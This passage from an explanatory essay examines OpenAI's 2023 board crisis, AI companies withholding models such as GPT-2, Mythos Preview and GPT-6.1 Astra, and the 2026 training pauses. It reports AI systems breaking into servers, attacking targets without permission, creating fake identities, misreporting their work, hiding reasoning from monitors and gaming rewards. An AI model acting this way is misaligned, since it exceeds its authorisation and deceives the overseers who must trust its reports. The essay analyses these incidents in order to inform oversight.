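Secrecy also kept the directors from finding out how the staff would react. A journalist has written that Sutskever expected employees to cheer. Sutskever denied this in his deposition but said that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the directors had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company. One frank conversation with a popular engineering manager might have corrected them, but it would have revealed the plan. They had discussed Altman's faults with Murati without making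 sure that she would defend his dismissal.

Once Altman was out on Friday afternoon, the directors no longer needed secrecy to surprise him. They could then have interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon openly and given staff two or three dated examples while a law firm investigated the rest. They could also have suspended Altman pending that inquiry instead of dismissing him, which employees might have found easier to accept. Perhaps the directors were still vague on Sunday because they feared a lawsuit from Altman or wanted to protect Murati, but by Monday employees had concluded that the board had nothing to tell them.

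The four directors who already had the memo could have prepared the explanation before Friday without telling anyone else. They needed only to pick the examples they could best support and agree on the wording. Sutskever's testimony that he expected little reaction suggests why they didn't, since people don't spend much time preparing to defend a decision they think nobody will mind.

### The contest over the record

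Altman's return settled who would run OpenAI, but not whether the directors' accusation was true. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of a few hundred words when it announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

Both sides can quote the summary of WilmerHale's review. The directors' supporters can cite its conclusions that the original announcement "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons, and that they acted within their broad discretion. Altman's supporters can cite the finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal". However, few kinds of misconduct oblige a board to fire someone, and the summary leaves out whether Altman's conduct was enough to justify his dismissal.

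It also does not address whether Altman had been candid. Finding that the directors accurately reported their reasons means only that they believed them. An investigator who had read 30,000 documents could presumably have said whether Altman misled the directors about GPT-4 Turbo, and employees had asked for that kind of specific fact. According to Robertson and colleagues, Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that her biggest worry about the aftermath was that the firm, in her view, had not told the public what really happened. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly neutral.

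The independence of the inquiry is also in dispute. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, and the economist Larry Summers oversaw it. McCauley testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and she recalled Taylor saying he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. The public cannot judge from the summary whether Taylor's connections affected the inquiry.

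Far more came out about the dismissal because Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. His lawyers wanted to use the dismissal to show that the nonprofit could not control Altman, so the directors and executives had to answer questions about it under oath.

The witnesses had their own interests. Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Murati had founded a competing company. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticized decision of their careers. Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The most persuasive testimony went against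 the witness's own side. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked his claims, and Murati, who had wanted Altman to stay, testified that he had deceived her.

The case ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. After deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

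Altman won the lawsuit outright, and his supporters could present the verdict as vindication, but nobody asked the jury whether he had been candid with his board. The jury was considering claims about a charity's assets. The directors had dismissed Altman less than a year before the federal suit began, so the dismissal cannot have been what Musk was too late to sue over. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported, but even a successful appeal would revive the dispute over OpenAI's conversion to a business, in which the dismissal was only a piece of evidence.

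## Refusing to release a model: precaution or publicity

OpenAI's directors lost the support of their staff partly because almost nobody saw the evidence against Altman. A company that refuses to release an AI model has a similar problem, because the public sees little of the evidence behind the decision, and the company also has a product to promote.

Customers can't tell whether a company that withholds a model is being careful or timid, because they never see whether the model would have harmed them. The company could publish its test results, but outsiders can't repeat the tests on a model they don't have. If the model is dangerous because it is good at something harmful, such as breaking into computers, the published details may also help attackers.

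An AI company that withholds a model for being too good at hacking also advertises itself, because it tells investors that it can build a very capable model. A recall for faulty brakes, by contrast, doesn't make a car sound more impressive. There is less reason to suspect a company of seeking publicity when the model has a fault, such as lying to its users, because customers don't want a faulty model.

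### GPT-2 and the charge of a stunt

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a prompt, GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of passable prose, including a news report about unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI published a research paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

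OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Size usually means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| 3 May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Critics called the decision a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip company Nvidia, complained that OpenAI was hyping its work, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to check the results. Some journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but most researchers could not, and news outlets soon ran headlines saying OpenAI had called the model too dangerous to release. In March, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. These events made the accusation easy to believe,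 though they don't prove that OpenAI wanted the headlines.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI had also built a detector that identified about 95 percent of the full model's output.

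The lack of known misuse could mean that the danger had always been small, that the delay had given people time to prepare, or that nobody had noticed the misuse. An unplanned test provides some evidence. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. A model of roughly the same power was public for more than two months before OpenAI released its own, and no wave of fake news followed. This suggests that OpenAI overestimated the short-term danger, though waiting nine months did little harm.

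Later retellings have shortened the story in a way that makes OpenAI look worse. Kobie (2026) wrote in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, an article about a later refusal, that OpenAI had held back an early GPT model as too dangerous "before it then unveiled ChatGPT". ChatGPT came out more than three and a half years after the GPT-2 announcement and used a much later model. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full and reported on the results. Readers who know only the short version will think the company raised a false alarm, and will probably discount the next warning before looking at the evidence.

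### Google holds back a chatbot, then hurries

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not let the public use it. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public release. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives refused because the system did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left that year and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

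OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At a Google staff meeting the next month, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up if its chatbot gave people wrong information.

Google's reputational reason for holding back its chatbot depended on what competitors did. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, having no chatbot could hurt Google's reputation more than having one that made mistakes. This reason for waiting disappeared within a few months, though the chatbot's tendency to make things up hadn't changed much.

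In February 2023 Google announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. Its promotional demonstration contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway.

The New York Times and Bloomberg reported in April that staff had tried to stop the launch of Bard. One employee wrote on an internal forum, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Bloomberg also reported that an employee thought Bard's answers about scuba diving could get someone killed. According to the Times, two reviewers recommended against the release, and Jen Gennai, who led their group, removed that recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks that the reviewers had left out. Senior leaders then approved what she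 called a limited experimental launch.

Gennai also told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. So the label changed who had a say in the launch as well as what users expected, much like the milder label NASA gave to foam loss before Columbia's last flight. Calling Bard an experiment was partly fair, since Google did limit access at first and warned people about mistakes, but the label did not reduce the danger to a diver who followed Bard's bad advice.

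### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Fortune found a description of an unreleased Anthropic model among company documents that anyone could open online. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not make it generally available because it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to about 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a tool as good.

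Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview. It said its safety policy had not required this, so it could have released the model without breaking a promise.

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that programmers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But more than 99 percent had no fix yet, and describing those would have helped attackers find them.

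Anthropic published hashes of its descriptions of some of the unfixed flaws. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document, and changing a single letter of the document gives a completely different string. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. Once programmers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic can publish the original description, and anyone can run the calculation and check that the strings match. A match proves that Anthropic had the description in April, though security experts would still have to read it to judge whether the flaw was serious.

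Altman accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing. Soon after, his own company, OpenAI, planned a similar restriction, initially giving only a group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* counts Google as a third company that gives only vetted users access to its most capable cybersecurity tools. The spread of these restrictions suggests that the danger was real, but it could also mean that rivals copied a successful marketing tactic.

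Researchers outside the company disagreed about how special the model was. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended practice network. The security start-up AISLE reported that small, cheap models could spot some of the same flaws when AISLE showed them the relevant piece of code. That is a much easier task, because most of the work is finding the faulty line among millions.

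Anthropic's staff lost little from the decision, since they could keep using the model. This may be one reason a refused release doesn't provoke the kind of revolt that followed Altman's dismissal.

Anthropic has since released other powerful models, including Claude Fable 5.2 to the public in November 2026. Rivals had caught up by then. In December the AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, had broken into the institute's hardest practice network in every completed run. The public gets that model with safeguards, so the danger isn't the same, but the comparison suggests that Anthropic's refusal gave the world months rather than years to prepare. The best measure of the refusal's value would be how many serious flaws programmers fixed in those months because of Glasswing.

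### GPT-6.1 Astra and the bar it missed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" roughly means doing what people want. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI had built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Futurum Group also notes that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model set off about half as many serious warnings as the old one.

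On 28 September, the AISI published a less favorable result. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the tests were different, but they are a good reason not to accept a company's claim that a model is safe or unsafe based on one test.

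The same day, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it acted without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

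In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and one that never stops and so eventually does something nobody authorized. Her account explains how the same update could make a model better at its work and worse at obeying limits.

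The concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers, and the company held the model back, whereas Thiokol's engineers were overruled when they argued against launching Challenger in 1986. The word "bar" implies that a model has to pass before anyone can release it, so the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to launch. But OpenAI explained why the model failed in interviews and statements, without publishing a report that outsiders could check, so they can't tell how high the bar was.

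The journalist Zeff wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release, while Beaumont, another journalist, wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" it. Both words fit because OpenAI dropped this version but planned to build later ones from the same underlying model, though "scrapping" makes the sacrifice sound larger. Readers can judge how much OpenAI gave up by looking at what it released next and when.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but was alarmed that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He pointed out that the company had repeatedly failed to control its own agents and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that some of the agents had got into government medical data. He expected people to accuse OpenAI of seeking attention but thought the accusation weak, because some users were already promising to switch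 to Anthropic and talk of unsafe models seemed to be frightening investors.

The timing complicates both the precaution and the publicity explanations. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, when the company would normally want a new model to show. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump that day, amid pressure on the industry to answer for the ways people could abuse its products, so a new example of restraint was useful. OpenAI had already paused some training over similar worries.

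On 17 November, fifty days after the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model's successor. OpenAI presented the new models as "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the highlights quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

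That sounds uncomfortably like one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from being released. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-6 Astra hid a problem in 2 percent of its reports, GPT-6.1 in 8 percent and GPT-6.2 in 3 percent. In that case, OpenAI fixed most of the fault and was right to release GPT-6.2. If GPT-6.1's figure was also 3 percent, OpenAI lowered its standard for release. Nobody outside the company can tell which happened without GPT-6.1's scores. Unlike the flaws that Mythos Preview found, those scores would be little use to an attacker.

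The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when a task looks like a test can earn the same score as its predecessor and still behave worse in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, and he considered the model "pretty misaligned". Altman was milder at the launch, acknowledging that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models nice to work with.

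### Staff who doubt that some models can ever go out

A week after the GPT-6.2 launch, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

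They worry that the usual ways of checking a model are failing. Companies improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them.

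Unlike the OpenAI staff who backed Altman in 2023, the employees who spoke to Mills distrust their executives and want more restraint. They fear that their leaders will choose profits over safety, and several said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

In public, the executives have been saying much the same things as their staff. Altman praised a proposal by his chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, quoted an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which warned that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The two groups agree on much of the problem, but the employees are unsure what the executives will do when acting on it costs money, and another essay is unlikely to reassure them.

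It is also hard to know how common the doubt is. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small share of two large workforces, and worried employees have more reason to talk to journalists than contented ones do.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. The spokesperson also pointed to a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to improve security.

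Anthropic's first point is a good one, and it is a problem for anyone who treats refusing to release a model as the safe choice. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Withholding a model keeps it away from careless and malicious customers, but doesn't stop it from escaping the company's own computers. Some of the employees' proposed remedies would leave the most powerful models running inside the companies indefinitely, and would address only the danger from customers.

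A company can still benefit from a model it refuses to release. If its staff used the model to prove a major mathematical conjecture, for example, the company could publish the proof and gain prestige without letting anyone outside use the model. It would lose some sales but could keep using the model for its own work.

The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports that President Trump called demands for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. So the executives face some politicians who think they exaggerate the danger and some employees who think they don't take it seriously enough.

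### What a sincere refusal would look like

The stopping rule from the shuttle cases compares the expected loss (p × L) with the cost of stopping (C). Here the rule must also include the value of the publicity (V), so a self-interested company will withhold a model when p × L + V > C.

If the publicity from withholding a model is worth more than the lost sales, withholding pays even when there is no chance of harm. Outsiders then can't infer from the refusal that the company is worried about safety. Suppose withholding a model costs a company $200 million in sales and brings publicity worth $50 million. The company must expect at least $150 million of harm, or it would have released the model. But if it can still sell the model to selected customers, so that the refusal costs only $40 million, a company with no safety worries would also withhold it for the publicity.

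A weakness of the rule is that L is the harm as the company counts it, so fear of lawsuits would produce the same behavior as concern for the public. Google's reluctance to release LaMDA was probably sincere, but Dean explained it in terms of what a mistake would do to Google.

What a company gives up by withholding a model is only one measure of its sincerity. A sincere company should also be willing to share its evidence, as far as it safely can, and let someone else check it. The three refusals differ on each of these measures.

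| Refusal | Cost to the company | Evidence it shared | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Almost none, since OpenAI had no product to sell | A paper, then larger and larger versions | Research partners studied the larger versions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Sales to the general public, partly offset by sales to chosen organizations | A long safety report, some fixed flaws, and hashes for others | The AISI and the Glasswing partners used the model |
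| GPT-6.1 Astra | The loss of a flagship due in October, with the next one following in mid-November | A description of two faults | None announced |

Judged by what the company gave up, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra has the strongest claim to sincerity. OpenAI gave up a finished product with a launch date and admitted that the product misled people, which is poor advertising. Jain also called the model unusually persistent, which customers might like, but a company that only wanted to advertise persistence could have released the model and let people see it.

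Withholding Mythos Preview looks less like precaution when judged by what it cost Anthropic. The company set a price of $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) for Glasswing participants whose free credits had run out, five times what it charged for its best public model at the time. Anthropic also got to know the security departments of some of the world's largest companies. The evidence is much stronger, though, because partners went looking for the flaws and would have found out if Anthropic had invented them.

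GPT-2 is the hardest of the three to judge because OpenAI gave up so little by refusing to release it. The strongest sign of good faith is that OpenAI kept releasing larger versions and then published a finding that made its original fears look exaggerated. A company that cared only about its image would have had every reason to let the subject drop.

Motives can also be mixed. A researcher may be frightened of a model while a colleague in marketing is delighted by the coverage, and the company's decision will reflect both. Evidence that a company gained from a refusal therefore doesn't show that it invented the danger. A company can also sincerely believe a model is dangerous and be wrong, as the GPT-2 case suggests.

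Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, so that the public doesn't have to guess at anyone's motives. This would help most with models that a company wants to sell. A regulator that reviews only planned releases would never look at a model the company has already withdrawn, so nobody would check whether the company's stated reason for withdrawing it was true. OpenAI could have made that check possible by giving GPT-6.1 Astra to the AISI and letting the institute publish its findings. People could then have compared the model that OpenAI refused to release with the one it released seven weeks later.

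## Pausing work under thresholds set in advance

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't meet a standard that outsiders couldn't see. A company can instead make a threshold commitment, in which it publishes the threshold in advance and promises what it will do when a model crosses it. People then debate whether stopping is justified before anyone's project is at stake.

Suppose managers at the invented AI company agreed last spring to delay any model that deletes off-limits files in more than 0.5 percent of trials. The tester's model did so in three of 400 trials, or 0.75 percent. The sales director has a launch event booked, but she can hardly call a delay excessive, because she accepted the rule before she knew whose launch it would affect. She can still dispute the count, so the argument shifts from how much danger justifies a delay to whether all three deletions are valid. If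 one was caused by a fault in the test, the rate falls to exactly 0.5 percent and the launch goes ahead.

### The right to stop the line

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, which lights a sign and calls the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the worker's station, and stops there only if the two of them haven't fixed the fault. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case about Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

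So roughly eleven pulls in twelve result in no lost production. Workers can pull the cord without being sure there is a fault, since they are only asking for help, and team leaders answer it so often that nobody wonders what a pull means. Everyone also learns within a minute or two whether there was a fault, whereas people who stop a dangerous job seldom get that confirmation.

In oil drilling and other hazardous industries, employers often give workers "stop-work authority", the right to halt any job they believe is unsafe. The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had this right in April 2010, when they misread a pressure test on a well in the Gulf of Mexico and carried on. The well blew out and 11 people died. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that investigated the disaster, includes findings from a survey of the crew a few weeks before the blowout. The reviewers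 had rated the rig fairly strong on safety management, but 46 percent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

That question was about colleagues, so the answers don't show how many respondents were afraid themselves. Fear also can't explain the misread test. The people who accepted the result had found an innocent explanation for it, and a right to stop work doesn't help people who see no reason to stop.

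A threshold commitment could help with both problems. Nobody has to be brave enough to call for a pause, because a test result triggers it, though somebody still has to declare that the test has produced that result. People also know in advance which result should worry them.

### The rule OpenAI had written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds, High and Critical, for the abilities the company feared most. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it also promised safeguards during development, partly because such a model might break into OpenAI's own systems.

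OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. It had not yet done so, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The halt could therefore be long or very short, depending on how quickly the company wrote its own standard.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argued that the framework did not bind the company to any particular practice for reducing risk.

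### The pause of August 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let the work resume piece by piece under stricter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release.

According to OpenAI's own posts, the company concluded on the night of 6 August, after several days of testing Astra, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

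| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers | Paused some training for two weeks and restricted other research |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | It wanted more evidence that its models were aligned | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
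| 28 August | New safety requirements were in place | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Astra did meet the Critical threshold | Said it would release Astra soon |

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies", which is fair. Smaller training runs, some work on Astra and all the customer products continued. Still, the people running the pause did not describe it as a formality. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", in an interview that Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, quoted on 20 August. The largest run restarted eight days later.

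In the framework, a finding that a model is Critical leads to a halt. In practice, OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it announced that finding, and it announced the finding together with its plan to release the model. The company can defend this order because it had only promised to halt until it had adequate safeguards, and by September it believed it had them. But it had worked out what counted as adequate during the pause, so outsiders had no earlier standard to hold it to.

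The expense and delay are only partly public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate leaves out the delay, which was probably the largest cost.

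On 7 August, the day OpenAI announced its concern about Astra, Sam Altman posted that the company was working to make the model "generally available" and that the extra safety work would take a bit longer, "but hopefully not too long!" (Benzinga, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’*, 2026). This made the pause easier to support, because people who were counting on the product would face a delay of a few weeks rather than lose it. The safety researcher Boaz Barak wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" and described the aim as sharing Astra safely with people who defend computer systems (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, 2026). The pause could therefore be backed both by staff who wanted a launch and by those who wanted caution.

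But Altman had announced the outcome before the tests were finished. Anyone at OpenAI who then found a reason never to release Astra would have had to persuade the chief executive to break a public promise.

### Whether the rule caused the pause

OpenAI gave more than one explanation. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to 杨宸's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Altman said that the decision came from a series of research observations and that no single event had been decisive. But a spokesperson told Fortune that "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

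The explanation for a pause affects how people judge the company. People see a company as responsible if it pauses because its tests show a model getting too capable, but as repairing damage if it pauses after an accident.

The dates suggest that the accident prompted the two-week halt. By 18 August OpenAI described the halt as already completed, so it must have started by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that a member of OpenAI's technical staff had told a conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The written threshold can't have triggered a halt that began before anyone thought a model had reached it.

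The framework had more effect afterward. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and tests. It also applied its strictest security to work involving the model. The company had followed the framework before without an accident prompting it. In June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold in biology, it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing. It didn't pause, but the framework doesn't call for a pause at that level.

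Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that some of the August measures went beyond the framework. He also admitted that the company already had tools that could detect what a model intended to do, but had not used them in the test that went wrong because it had underestimated the system. Any rule that depends on how capable a model seems has this weakness, because a company that underestimates a model will also believe the model is below the threshold.

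The pause needed executive support, whatever triggered it. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. In August the leaders supported the pause. Helen Toner, who had helped dismiss Altman in 2023, called it a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

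The leaders also had their own reasons to agree. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Pachocki, had signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

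The incident probably started the pause, and the framework shaped what happened to Astra afterward. Nobody had to use the framework against an executive who wanted to continue working, which would be a much better test of it.

The dispute within the industry continued after the pause. In September a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how high the stakes were, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). Two days after the Fortune report, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cited a Bloomberg story that, at a staff meeting, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies.

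### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic once made the clearest promise of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to do the same as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report.

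In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.

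Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Governments could have helped, but Anthropic found that they had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, discuss another of the company's reasons, which applies to every threshold commitment. A company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a very expensive response. Suppose a pause would cost $500 million and the test results are unclear. The people who interpret the results work for the company that would lose the money. They might therefore judge the results more honestly if the required response were milder.

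Anthropic argued mainly that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones take the lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 4 percent if every company pauses, 6 percent if none does, and 8 percent if only Anthropic does. Anthropic should then want everyone to pause but refuse to pause alone. If the last figure is 5 percent instead of 8, it should pause even if nobody joins it. The argument therefore depends on how much harm its rivals would do with the lead, and on how much of its own lead Anthropic would lose by pausing.

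OpenAI's experience in August is slight evidence that a short pause need not stop a company from competing. It held up some of its most important work for weeks and still launched Astra in September. Anthropic was worried about a longer pause, which might have had to last until someone invented the missing safeguards.

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a list of nonbinding goals, and a plan to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable.

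Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought a pause would have been a believable signal of danger, whereas a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies a release would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They eventually decided it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They pointed out that a footnote in the old policy had always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor didn't match them. Many people had thought the promise was unconditional, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them.

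OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

Honesty is a good defense of the revision, but employees lost a promise they could use to argue for a pause. Under the old policy, a researcher who thought a model was too dangerous could cite that promise and argue only about whether the safeguards were good enough. Now she also has to persuade her colleagues that stopping is the right response, which the promise was supposed to have settled, while a release date approaches and competitors catch up.

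Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also went through four more versions between April and July. A rule that the company can rewrite every few weeks doesn't constrain it much, though the changes may have been small, and a young technology needs rules that people can correct.

### A single number as the limit

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

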